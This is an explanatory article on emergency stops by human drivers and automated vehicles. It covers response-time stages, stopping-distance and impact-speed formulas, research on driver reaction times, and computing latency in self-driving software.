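# Emergency braking by automated vehicles and human drivers: response time, stopping distance and pedestrian safety

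## The parts of an emergency stop

An emergency stop is the hardest braking that a driver or a computer can call for when something enters the car's path. In a city, this is often a pedestrian. Whether the car hits the pedestrian, and at what speed, depends mostly on how fast it was going, how soon the brakes come on and how quickly it then slows. Companies that build self-driving cars argue that their vehicles handle these emergencies better than people do. A difficult case for this claim occurred in January 2026, when a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, struck a nine-year-old in Santa Monica, California.

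Comparing human drivers with automated vehicles is difficult because a single figure such as "reaction time" or "stopping distance" covers several processes.

### From first sight to standstill

An emergency stop has five key moments: the hazard becomes visible, the driver or the system recognises it, the brake command goes out, the car reaches full deceleration, and the car stops or collides. Response time runs from when the hazard becomes visible to the start of braking. Brake build-up time runs from the brake command, or from when the driver's foot touches the pedal, to full deceleration.

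*Forensic collision investigation* (2022), a Royal Society guide for British judges, divides a human driver's response into four stages. Light from the hazard reaches the eye (detection), the brain separates a shape from its background (perception), the driver understands that the shape is a hazard (recognition), and the driver decides what to do and moves a foot (physical response). The guide ranks recognition as the most important stage. A dark patch on the road may be a pedestrian, a shadow or a piece of litter, and the driver cannot respond suitably until they have worked out which.

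A self-driving car goes through a comparable chain. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (Lowe and Guvenç, 2021) describes one version, in which sensors and perception software feed a running model of the surroundings, planning software picks a manoeuvre and a path, and control software turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Perception latency is only the part of the response time spent sensing, recognising and tracking an object. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), a study of driverless racing cars, treats end-to-end latency as the machine's counterpart of human reaction time, but describes even this comparison as rough, since a driver who knows the track can brake partly from memory.

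An automated driving system can recognise a hazard and still fail to brake hard enough to avoid it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a driving model in simulation and found that the presence of a hazard could be decoded almost perfectly, well before the model's plan changed in response. In 24 scenes where only braking would avoid a stopped car, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second and hit the car in 13. With added guidance it hit none, which suggests that the fault lay somewhere between recognising the hazard and braking. This was a research model in a simulator, so the result may not apply to robotaxis, but it is a good reason to time a machine's response up to the start of braking and not just to the first detection.

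Deciding when to start timing the response is also difficult. According to the Royal Society, anyone reconstructing a crash has to choose between the moment the hazard became detectable and the moment a driver could be expected to look at it. Pedestrians also tend to come into view gradually. Calculating when they first become visible is trivial if the parked car hiding them is a plain box, but much harder for a real car with a sloping bonnet and windscreen.

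An automated vehicle's sensors sit in different places from a driver's eyes, which affects when a pedestrian comes into view. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, modelled a car passing large parked camper vans. They point out that wide-angle sensors at the front corners can see past the vans earlier than sensors on the roof or windscreen, while a roof sensor might see over a low bonnet from far away. An automated vehicle can therefore start braking earlier without responding any faster, because the pedestrian came into view sooner.

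Brake pressure at the wheels can then take several tenths of a second to approach its maximum, even after a firm, rapid push on the pedal, according to the Royal Society. *An affordable tool based on a pedestrian-vehicle collision model* (2021) treats this mechanical delay as a separate interval of 0.4 to 0.75 seconds after the driver's reaction. Some published "reaction times" include the delay and others don't, so two figures may differ even if the drivers reacted equally quickly.

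### Automated vehicles, emergency braking and supervised assistance

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human ready to take over at any moment. An automated vehicle is a car that such a system drives. The usual scale of automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering-standards body SAE International. It runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full automation, and applies the term ADS from Level 3 upwards. Level 3 is an awkward case because the system drives but a person must remain available to take over on request, according to *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo's taxis belong at Level 4, where the system drives within a limited service area and needs no such person. In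 June 2026, Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the US Transportation Department had proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation. The occupants of a car without pedals could not make an emergency stop themselves.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has a much narrower role than an automated driving system (ADS). It brakes a human-driven car when a collision is imminent. It typically sounds and flashes a warning first, then applies the brakes if the driver brakes too late or too gently. According to Lowe and Guvenç, it keeps braking until the car has stopped or slowed enough for the danger to pass. SAE does not classify AEB as driving automation because it intervenes only momentarily and leaves the driver's role unchanged. An ADS, by contrast, avoids crashes as part of its ordinary work.

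Automatic emergency braking (AEB) affects how human drivers compare with automated vehicles. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published by the US regulator NHTSA in November 2026, describes AEB as standard on almost all light-duty vehicles, so the human driver of a new car usually has automatic braking as a backup. In preliminary tests, however, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that a stricter federal standard would require AEB to brake for pedestrians at speeds up to 45 mph and to detect them in darkness as well as daylight. NHTSA now proposes to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. AEB also makes crash evidence harder to interpret, because lit brake lights no longer prove that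 the driver had reacted.

People mistake supervised driver assistance for self-driving more often than any other category. The software steers, accelerates and brakes continuously, but a person must watch the road and step in when needed. The best-known example, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), remains a Level 2 system, and the person at the wheel is responsible throughout (TechSpot, 2026, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*). Tesla changed the name to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old one misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). It now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only in cars that join its robotaxi fleet (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

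In a supervised car, either the software or the person supervising it can make an emergency stop. If the software fails to brake, the person has to notice the pedestrian and realize that the car is not braking. Figures for supervised cars therefore measure the combined performance of the software and the person, and are little guide to how either would perform alone.

### Stopping distance and impact speed

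The distance a car needs to stop is the distance it covers before braking plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here d is the total stopping distance in metres, measured from where the car was when the hazard became visible; v is the car's speed at that moment, in metres per second; t is the response time in seconds; and a is the deceleration, a positive number in metres per second squared. Engineers often give deceleration as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared).

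The formula holds when the car keeps a constant speed during the response time and then slows at a constant rate until it stops. In practice, the stopping distance is slightly shorter if the driver has already lifted off the accelerator and slightly longer on a downhill slope. The University of Idaho's version of the braking term adds the gradient to the friction coefficient, and on a 5% descent this lengthens an 8-metre braking distance by about half a metre. Brakes also take time to reach full force. If deceleration climbs steadily to its full value over 0.3 seconds, the car travels roughly 1.6 metres further at 25 mph, about the same as if the response time were 0.15 seconds longer.

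When the car cannot stop in time, what matters is the speed that remains at contact. Braking at a steady rate over a distance s takes 2as off the square of the speed, a relation that crash investigators use in reverse to work out a car's original speed from its tyre marks. If the hazard appears at a distance D ahead, the car has D − v·t left for braking, and so:

v_i = √(v² − 2a(D − v·t))

The impact speed v_i is in metres per second and the distance D is in metres; the other symbols keep their meanings. This formula applies only when D is between v·t and d. If D is shorter than v·t, the car reaches the pedestrian before braking starts, so the impact speed is v. If D is longer than d, the car stops before reaching the pedestrian, so the expression under the root is negative and there is no impact speed. Both formulas also assume that the pedestrian stays in front of the car. In reality, people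 can step clear or run into the side of a car that has already stopped.

### The same stop at 25 mph and at 65 mph

This example assumes a steady deceleration of 0.8 g, or 7.85 metres per second squared, and response times of 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. These times are illustrative, because the Royal Society expects an alert driver in good daylight to take anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5 seconds or more to respond.

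| Speed | Response time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Share before braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.5 s | 5.6 m | 8.0 m | 13.5 m | 41% |
| 25 mph | 1.5 s | 16.8 m | 8.0 m | 24.7 m | 68% |
| 65 mph | 0.5 s | 14.5 m | 53.8 m | 68.3 m | 21% |
| 65 mph | 1.5 s | 43.6 m | 53.8 m | 97.4 m | 45% |

At 25 mph, braking takes 8 metres in both cases, but the extra second before braking adds 11 metres and makes the stop 83% longer. At 65 mph, the extra second adds 29 metres but makes the stop only 43% longer. Discrepancies of a tenth of a metre are due to rounding.

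The distance travelled before braking grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of speed. The two are equal when the response time t = v/(2a), where v is the initial speed and a is the deceleration. This is 0.7 seconds at 25 mph and 1.9 seconds at 65 mph. On a city street at 25 mph, a driver, human or automated, who takes longer than about 0.7 seconds to respond therefore covers more than half the stopping distance before braking begins.

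Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph. With the 0.5-second response, the car stops 1.5 metres short of the pedestrian. With the 1.5-second response, it hits the pedestrian at 25 mph, because it travels 16.8 metres before braking begins. If the pedestrian were 20 metres ahead, the car with the slower response would have 3.2 metres to brake and would still hit the pedestrian at about 19 mph.

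Published stopping distances depend heavily on what they are used for. *Tech Note #35*, a guide to US road design, assumes a response time of 2.5 seconds and a deceleration of 11.2 feet per second squared, about 0.35 g. That gives a stopping distance of 46 metres from 25 mph, more than three times the shortest figure in the table. Road designers want a margin that covers nearly every driver, so comparing their figure with a robotaxi's best stop would unfairly favour the robotaxi.

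### Sooner, harder, or slower to begin with

A claim that automated vehicles stop better than people can mean that the vehicles start braking sooner, that they brake harder, or that they were driving at a better speed beforehand.

At 25 mph, each second of delay saved shortens the stopping distance by 11 metres, whether the driver recognises the hazard sooner or moves a foot to the brake faster. *Analysis and Evaluation of Real-time and Safety Characteristics of IEEE 802.11p protocol* (2016), a study of radio warnings for drivers, likewise adds network delay to the driver's perception time in its collision test.

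Braking harder shortens the stopping distance less at town speeds than at higher speeds. Going from 0.8 g to 1 g saves 1.6 metres at 25 mph, as much as responding 0.14 seconds sooner, and nearly 11 metres at 65 mph. Tyres and road surface limit how hard any car can brake, whether the driver is human or automated. Within that limit, drivers differ in whether they use all the braking available, and many cars already have a brake-assist system that adds pressure when it detects an emergency push on the pedal.

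Speed beforehand can outweigh both. Graubohm and colleagues turn the stopping formula round to find the highest speed from which a car could still stop. In the symbols above:

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − a·t

For the pedestrian at 15 metres, this gives a limit of about 27 mph for a machine that responds in 0.5 seconds and 17 mph for a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds. The rule requires very low speeds when a pedestrian could be hiding right beside the lane. With a 1-second response, a deceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared and a 1-metre gap to a parked camper van, Graubohm and colleagues calculated a limit that briefly fell below 1 metre per second, slower than walking pace, on a street with a posted limit of 50 km/h. Human drivers do not usually slow down that much, and the researchers thought the effect on traffic would probably be unacceptable. They argued that developers should not decide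 alone which of these collisions a car need not avoid.

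## How long human drivers take to respond

In the traditional account, response time is the sum of the times for the stages already described, from detecting the hazard to moving a foot to the brake. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), a US handbook for road designers, follows this account. It measures response time up to the moment the driver begins the manoeuvre, for instance when the foot first touches the brake pedal. If response time is a property of the driver, researchers can measure it in one setting and apply it in another.

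### Green's values and the road designer's 2.5 seconds

The best-known figures come from a 2000 review by the psychologist Marc Green. According to *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016), Green found that response time depends most on whether the driver expects the event. Drivers who fully anticipate it brake after 0.70 to 0.75 seconds. They take about 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common event, such as the car in front showing its brake lights, and about 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as something suddenly entering their path.

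It isn't obvious which value fits a pedestrian. Green's website, Visual Expert, uses 1.5 seconds for a pedestrian who enters the lane. But TRL's *Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events*, a British simulator study, describes a pedestrian crossing from behind a parked vehicle as familiar but unexpected, which sounds more like Green's middle category. At 25 mph, a vehicle travels 2.8 metres further with the longer response time than with the shorter one.

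Road designers assume a longer time, 2.5 seconds, because it has to cover nearly every driver. AASHTO (1994), the association of US state highway officials, chose this figure because it had been enough for about 90% of the drivers in an early study. AASHTO also thought a driver was likely to be more alert on a city street, with parked cars and driveways all around, than on a motorway.

In *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025) propose cutting the design value to 2.2 seconds. That was the 90th percentile response time in crashes and near-crashes recorded by instruments in volunteers' cars. The average was 1.3 seconds.

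In a compilation of earlier studies of drivers who met something unexpected, average response times ranged from 0.96 to 1.51 seconds on test tracks and from 1.30 to 2.11 seconds in everyday driving. In one set of 159 everyday events, the slowest 5% of drivers took more than 8.4 seconds. Some of those drivers were distracted, but eight seconds is so long that timing probably started well before the situation became urgent.

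### More urgent hazards, quicker responses

In a reply to Green the same year, Heikki Summala objected that the three values took too little account of urgency. Drivers who had no warning of an obstacle braked after 1.0 to 1.3 seconds on average in fairly urgent situations, when a collision was about four seconds away. Markkula and colleagues interpreted Summala's evidence as showing that drivers can respond within a second even to a highly unexpected event if it is urgent enough.

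Experiments in which the car ahead brakes support the objection. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, report a meta-analysis of such experiments, some in simulators and some on roads or tracks. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds across studies. The time gap between the two cars when the first one braked explained 88% of the variance in these averages. That percentage does not apply to differences between individual drivers.

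Markkula and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real emergencies. They analysed recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which a car, truck or bus closed in on the vehicle ahead. They measured urgency by looming, the growth of the lead vehicle's image on the driver's retina. They divided the image's rate of growth by its size, which gives roughly one divided by the time left to collision, so a value of 0.2 per second means about five seconds remain.

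Of the 142 drivers who had looked away and looked back only after looming had passed 0.2 per second, 141 began braking within a second, and the average was 0.42 seconds. Among drivers who had their eyes on the road as looming reached that level, 66% braked within the following second, 16% had already braked and 18% took longer. Markkula and colleagues concluded that drivers respond fairly quickly to looming, which builds up after the first brake light, rather than slowly to the light itself.

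The sample contains only crashes and near-crashes, so it leaves out drivers who braked early and gently, as Markkula and colleagues point out. Markkula, Engström and Lodin (2019) later published a corrigendum, and researchers at Waymo still cite the paper's main finding that response timing depends on urgency.

The average of 0.42 seconds may be too short for a pedestrian emergency, even one that is far past the threshold from the start, such as when a pedestrian appears 15 metres, or 1.3 seconds, ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph. The drivers in the recordings were following a vehicle and only had to notice that it was getting closer. A driver who meets a pedestrian coming out from behind a van also has to work out what the object is.

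### Response as accumulated surprise

According to Engström and colleagues at Waymo, a second weakness in the traditional account is that it is hard to choose when to start timing a response. Suppose a car approaches on a side road and the driver on the main road expects it to give way. The car has been visible for several seconds, but it becomes a hazard only when it fails to slow down. Timing the driver from the first sight of the car would make a normal response look very slow.

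Their alternative starts from what the driver expects, which they call the prior belief. This belief need not be conscious. A driver following another car towards a red light expects that car to brake, so its brake lights do not change the driver's belief. If the same car brakes on an empty motorway, the evidence is surprising because it conflicts with the belief. As more surprising evidence arrives, the driver's belief shifts towards an impending collision, and the driver brakes or steers once the belief reaches a threshold.

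Drivers reach the threshold for responding sooner when the evidence of a hazard is stronger, which would explain why response time varies with urgency. A lower threshold also leads to faster responses, but drivers will sometimes respond when there is no hazard. If the threshold is high, they may respond too late.

Surprise can be given a number. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, describe several measures, of which the simplest is surprisal:

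S = −log P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability the observer gave event x before it happened. With natural logarithms, an event the observer thought 50% likely has a surprisal of 0.7, and one thought 1% likely has a surprisal of 4.6. The researchers took the probabilities from a machine-learning model that predicts where nearby vehicles will go. They applied it to recordings from Waymo cars, including one in which a vehicle suddenly cut in front of another.

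Older recordings usually lack the detail such a model needs, so Engström and colleagues had people mark two moments on video instead. The stimulus onset, T₁, is the first surprising evidence of a conflict, and the stimulus end, T₂, is when the evidence should have made the conflict clear. When a lead car braked, T₁ was its first surprising brake light or visible slowing, and T₂ was when its image began to grow faster than 0.05 radians per second, a cut-off the researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary. The interval from T₁ to T₂ is the ramp-up time.

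The videos came from SHRP2, a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their everyday driving. From 60 rear-end crashes and near-crashes, the researchers removed five in which the driver never responded, 14 in which the driver had looked away and one with a drowsy driver. After four further exclusions, mostly for missing data, 36 events remained. A straight line through them gave:

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

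Both times are measured in seconds from T₁. The response ends when the car starts to slow, so it includes foot movement and any initial brake lag. The correlation was 0.55, so ramp-up time explained about 30% of the variance between drivers. Waymo uses this approach in NIEON, its model of a non-impaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict.

The researchers then tested the formula on four simulator experiments that they had not used to fit it. In each one, a lead vehicle braked unexpectedly.

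| Time gap when the lead vehicle braked | Its deceleration | Ramp-up time | Average response observed | Average response predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 0.60 g | 0.7 s | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.51 g | 2.6 s | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.35 g | 2.9 s | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
| 2.5 s | 0.55 g | 3.6 s | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

The predictions explain 62% of the variance between the four averages. Green's 1.25 seconds is close only to the first average. The formula's largest error is in the last row, where its prediction is 0.8 seconds too short, though that experiment had only eight drivers. Three of the four ramp-up times also exceed the longest in the SHRP2 sample, 2.2 seconds.

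### An abrupt case and a gradual one

The formula is based on 36 rear-end conflicts, none of which involved a pedestrian, so the two cases below illustrate how it works and are not measurements. Engström and colleagues say that researchers could in principle write similar rules for pedestrians.

In the abrupt case, a child runs out from behind a parked van and is already in the car's lane when the driver first sees them. This first surprising evidence is enough to show that the driver needs to brake, so the ramp-up time is zero and the predicted response time is 0.63 seconds. At 25 mph, the car travels 7 metres before it begins to slow.

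In the gradual case, an adult stands at the kerb in full view, and the driver expects them to wait. The adult starts walking and takes two seconds to reach the car's lane. The predicted response time is 0.63 + 0.47 × 2, or 1.57 seconds, and the car travels 17.5 metres before it slows.

The driver in the gradual case has the longer response time but is in the better position, because they begin to brake 0.43 seconds before the adult enters the lane. The other driver begins 0.63 seconds after the child is in the lane. By this formula, the average driver brakes before the evidence is complete whenever the ramp-up time is longer than about 1.2 seconds. Average response times from different kinds of emergency therefore cannot show which driver did better. A fair comparison between a person and a machine must use the same emergency and start timing at the same point.

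The 0.63 seconds is also a short response time to expect from a driver when a pedestrian has been hidden. It is an average for attentive drivers who responded and who were already following the vehicle that became the hazard. In an older simulator experiment, drivers took about 0.8 seconds to lift off the accelerator or steer, and about 1 second to brake, when a car pulled out from the side at a junction.

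### Distraction, impairment, age and darkness

Distraction adds a few tenths of a second to response time in most of the studies that Savolainen and colleagues compiled. In the SHRP2 crashes and near-crashes, drivers who were doing something else while driving took 1.33 seconds on average to respond, compared with 1.12 seconds for those who were not. Another analysis found 1.55 seconds with distraction and 1.30 without, and a third found 2.11 and 1.58. At 25 mph, a car travels 2.4 to 5.9 metres further in the extra time.

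Such averages probably understate the danger of looking away. The drivers Markkula and colleagues studied braked very quickly once they looked back, so most of the harm came from the time they spent not looking. In 11 of the recordings, the driver's eyes were still off the road at the moment of collision or closest approach, so there was no response time to include in an average. Engström and colleagues excluded 14 drivers for looking away, a quarter of those who had responded, so an attentive driver is a higher standard than a typical one.

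The National Academies say that fatigue and impairment can lengthen a driver's response time but give no figure for either. Engström and colleagues excluded drivers whose records showed sleepiness, alcohol or other drugs, so their formula does not describe them.

Age made little difference to response time in the best-known comparison, a 1986 test by Olson and Sivak. When they met an unexpected object, 49 young drivers responded after 1.10 seconds on average and 15 older drivers after 1.06 seconds. When the drivers knew what was coming, the averages were 0.72 seconds for the young drivers and 0.73 seconds for the older ones.

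The method may have hidden part of the effect, however. According to Visual Expert, Olson and Sivak took drivers back to the scene and asked them where they had first seen the object. Response times measured from that point would leave out any extra time older drivers took to see it. The National Academies give reasons to expect such a delay, since older drivers are less sensitive to contrast and more affected by glare from oncoming headlights. They also need more time to make decisions and to move the controls.

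Poor visibility has the largest effect. For an unexpected obstacle, the National Academies give a response time of 1.6 seconds in good visibility and 5 seconds or more in poor visibility. Poor visibility here covers an unlit, unreflective obstacle at night or a camouflaged one in daylight that is at first outside the driver's line of sight. Most of the extra time presumably passes before the driver notices the obstacle. Most drivers travelling at 60 km/h (37 mph) or more on dipped headlights are too close to stop by the time they detect an unexpected object with very low contrast.

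Pedestrians are hard to notice even by day because they usually appear at the edge of the driver's vision, as Visual Expert points out. According to the National Academies, shifting attention to a new position takes 0.15 to 0.33 seconds.

Researchers have measured drivers' responses to pedestrian emergencies much less often than to rear-end ones. *Driver Response Time to Midblock Crossing Pedestrians* (2018), a simulator study with 50 drivers, noted that nobody had yet established how long drivers take to respond to a jaywalker who crosses from the far side of the road. The study counts lifting off the accelerator and swerving as responses, as well as braking, so its response times will tend to be shorter than those from studies that count only braking.

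### Braking or swerving

Drivers can also steer away from a hazard, and recent simulator work suggests that their choice of response depends on whether they can see a clear path. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) put 64 drivers on a simulated British road at 40 mph. After about 13 minutes of normal driving, an oncoming car drifted out of its lane. For some drivers, it kept crossing towards the kerb and left room near the centre of the road. For others, it stayed near the centre line and left room by the kerb. For the rest, it headed into the middle of their lane, and they could not tell where it would go next.

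When there was a clear gap on one side, nearly all drivers avoided a crash (19 of 21 with the gap near the centre and 20 of 21 with it by the kerb). When the oncoming car's path was ambiguous, 19 of 22 crashed, although all three groups had the same time to act. The three who avoided a crash steered towards the centre without braking. If the other car had returned to its own lane, they would have crashed, and some of the drivers who did crash would have been safe. Johnson and colleagues warn against judging a manoeuvre by an outcome that the driver could not have known.

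These drivers took between 3.5 and 4 seconds to brake or steer, far longer than any of Green's values. The oncoming car drifted gradually and needed just over five seconds to reach them, so the evidence built up slowly. The simulator was simple and posed no physical danger, and Johnson and colleagues expect the differences between the three situations to be more reliable than the times themselves.

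Drivers sometimes seem to wait on purpose. Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts*, combined simulator experiments with recordings of real driving. When an oncoming car crossed the centre line 2.5 seconds before impact, drivers braked about 1.5 seconds later. When it crossed about 3.5 seconds before impact, they took about 2.2 seconds to brake. Waiting gives the other driver time to correct the mistake, and in the events where that happened, a later response was associated with avoiding the crash. Drivers steered right, away from the oncoming lane on a US road, when that side was clear, but rarely when it had any obstacle.

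Braking is usually the better response at city speeds because a car can stop in a short distance. At higher speeds, steering around an obstacle takes less room than stopping. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) describes a computer model of a driver closing in on a vehicle ahead. The model brakes at lower speeds and swerves, with or without braking, at higher ones. It also swerves when the time gap is very short.

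In *Driver's Response and Behavior on Being Confronted with a Pedestrian* (1990), a simulator study of someone darting into the road, 55% of drivers steered to avoid the pedestrian. Almost 90% of the experienced drivers braked, but only half of the beginners did, so an average response time for braking leaves out the other half of the beginners.

In a 2019 simulator experiment that Johnson and colleagues review, drivers facing a pedestrian braked, and some also swerved in the direction the pedestrian was walking. Swerving that way leaves room if the pedestrian stops, but it keeps the car in the pedestrian's path if they keep walking.

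## How long an automated vehicle takes to respond

Each step from an automated vehicle's sensors to its brake command takes time, though the vehicle avoids the delay of a driver moving a foot to the pedal. Engineers have timed most of these steps in open-source driving software and in a carmaker's driving computer, and a crash investigator has timed automatic emergency braking on a test track. Robotaxi companies have published very little comparable data.

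### From the sensor to the brake command

An automated vehicle cannot respond to a pedestrian stepping into the road until a sensor captures them. *COLA*, a study of delays in self-driving software (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023), reports that cameras typically take 20 to 30 frames per second. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, typically completes 10 sweeps per second. A camera running at 30 frames per second captures the pedestrian within 33 milliseconds (ms). At 10 sweeps per second, a lidar can take up to 100 ms to point at them, and software that waits for the full rotation may receive the measurement up to another 100 ms later. Researchers at Waymo have noted that the time for a complete rotation can account for most of the delay in lidar-based perception.

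The computer then has to prepare the data, work out where the car is, find and track the objects around it, and plan a response. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed these stages on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The whole chain took 522 ms on average, including 281 ms for detection and tracking. Across all the stages, 369 ms of the total was spent passing data between programs rather than on calculation. He and Shi estimate that a faster way of passing data would cut the average to 290 ms, but they installed it in only one part of the vehicle's software and projected the rest.

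Perception also took most of the computing time in an earlier self-driving system, accounting for 74% of it, according to *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). How long perception takes depends heavily on the hardware. *On Designing Computing Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Tang and Liu, 2020) describes low-speed passenger pods made by PerceptIn. Detecting objects and judging their distance took 120 ms when that software shared a graphics chip with the program that locates the pod, and 77 ms after engineers moved the locating program to its own chip.

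Software that cannot keep up with its sensors may also skip data. In *ADPerf* (2025), a test of Autoware in a simulator, the detection software took 128 ms on average and dropped 6.8% of lidar frames. If a pedestrian first appears in a dropped frame, the software cannot detect them until the next frame.

Detectors sometimes report objects that are not there, so the tracking software typically waits until a new object has appeared in a set number of recent frames before passing it on, as Liu and colleagues explain. If the software requires three detections at ten frames per second, the wait adds at least 200 ms after the first detection. The prediction software then forecasts the pedestrian's path, and the planning software chooses to brake.

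The table adds up these stages for Autoware. The typical case uses He and Shi's averages and assumes three detections in a row. The slow case uses their 95th percentiles and assumes the longest wait for the lidar and two missed detections. The sensor and confirmation times were calculated, not measured.

| Stage | Published range | Typical case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar reaches the pedestrian and finishes its sweep | up to 200 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms |
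| Preparing the data | 44–250 ms | 91 ms | 127 ms |
| Locating the car | 19–260 ms | 31 ms | 67 ms |
| Detection and tracking | 189–515 ms | 281 ms | 396 ms |
| Confirmation over several frames | depends on the rule | 200 ms | 400 ms |
| Planning | 69–392 ms | 119 ms | 198 ms |
| Total | | 822 ms | 1,388 ms |

At 25 mph, the car travels 9.2 metres in the typical case and 15.5 metres in the slow one. He and Shi do not time prediction separately, and they stop timing before the brake command reaches the brakes, so the true totals would be slightly longer. They also contradict themselves about whether their figures include the time the sensor takes to capture the scene. If the figures do include it, the totals would be 100 to 200 ms shorter.

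Commercial hardware can be faster. Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026), in *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, timed a driving computer that Sony Honda Mobility and Honda developed for production cars. It produced a planned path an average of 296 ms after the camera's exposure, within a design limit of 350 ms. The computer starts a new cycle every 100 ms, so a pedestrian would appear on average 50 ms before the next one. With the same three-detection rule, the total is about 550 ms, during which a car at 25 mph travels about 6 metres. Saito and colleagues took their measurements in stationary and controlled scenarios and expect the times to vary more in heavy traffic.

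Remote staff play no part in emergency braking. Waymo said in February 2026 that its remote assistants do not watch the cars continuously. They answer questions that a car sends them, and the car can reject their advice. A message typically takes 150 ms to travel one way between a car and a US centre, or 250 ms if the centre is abroad. Sending a question and receiving the answer would therefore take 300 to 500 ms over the network, plus the time a person needs to read and reply.

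Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, also limits its remote staff to giving advice. It described this arrangement in reply to an inquiry into remote assistance at seven companies, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office opened in February 2026.

### Why the slowest cycles matter

An average response time does not show the cycles in which the computer runs slowly. At ten cycles per second, the slowest 5% occur about once every two seconds. A pedestrian can step out during any of them, so a large fleet will face some emergencies during slow cycles.

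Slow cycles are also more likely on busy streets, where pedestrians are most common. Liu and colleagues studied Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and found that heavy traffic made prediction take about 1.5 times as long and planning about 1.8 times as long, because these programs have to process each nearby road user. Programs can also slow each other down when they use memory or the graphics chip at the same time. One set of data transfers to that chip took less than 0.5 ms on average but 19 ms at worst.

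The way a system combines sensor results can turn a small delay into a larger one. Saito and colleagues' earlier design combined the results from all sensors every 100 ms, so one late result could delay the whole chain by a full cycle. Their new design starts combining the main results as soon as they arrive, but it needs the camera and lidar to stay closely synchronised. When the engineers removed that synchronisation, some programs ran too long and others stopped before finishing.

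A slower response can turn a near miss into a collision at full speed. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 25 mph and can brake at 0.8 g. If the car responds in 550 ms, it stops about a metre short of the pedestrian. If it responds in 822 ms, it hits the pedestrian at about 13 mph. If it responds in 1,388 ms, it reaches the pedestrian before it starts to brake.

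Liu and colleagues cite reports on commercial self-driving vehicles that show the same effect. At 5.6 metres per second (about 12.5 mph), a vehicle with an average latency of 164 ms could avoid an obstacle 5 metres away. When the latency was 740 ms, from the slow end of the range, the obstacle had to be at least 8.3 metres away.

The slow case in the table is probably too pessimistic. He and Shi give a 95th percentile of 789 ms for the whole chain, which is exactly the sum of the 95th percentiles of its four stages. This is correct only if all four stages run slowly in the same cycles. If they slowed down independently, the 95th percentile would be nearer 630 ms. The true figure is probably between the two, since heavy traffic slows several stages at once.

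Added delay can also have little effect on collisions up to a point, then increase them sharply. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment that added artificial delay to driving models. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the models collided in 0 to 25% of runs, depending on the model. With 200 ms, they collided in 83 to 100% of runs. The experiment tested the models on whole routes, so these thresholds do not carry over to an emergency stop.

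Designers can shorten the longest response times by having the software do less work when time is short. Liu and colleagues changed Apollo so that, when a deadline was close, it dealt with obstacles within 20 metres first and planned less far ahead. Together with better scheduling, this cut the average latency from 74 to 52 ms and the worst from 203 to 124 ms. Apollo's times look far shorter than Autoware's partly because the two studies used different hardware and timed different parts of the chain.

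Another option is a separate, simpler safety system. The Next Web (2026) reported that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a collision checker with its own perception software that can reject the main system's planned path.

### Computing delay and recognition delay

Computing delay is the time the software takes to process one set of sensor data. Recognition delay is the time before the results show a pedestrian the vehicle needs to respond to. A system that produces a new result every 100 ms may still need several results to identify a half-hidden shape as a child about to cross.

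The usual measure of latency covers only the computing delay and, as Liu and colleagues point out, assumes that the software detects any change in the scene at once. But the tracking software may need several frames to register a new object, and the prediction software may need several more to change its forecast of what a road user will do.

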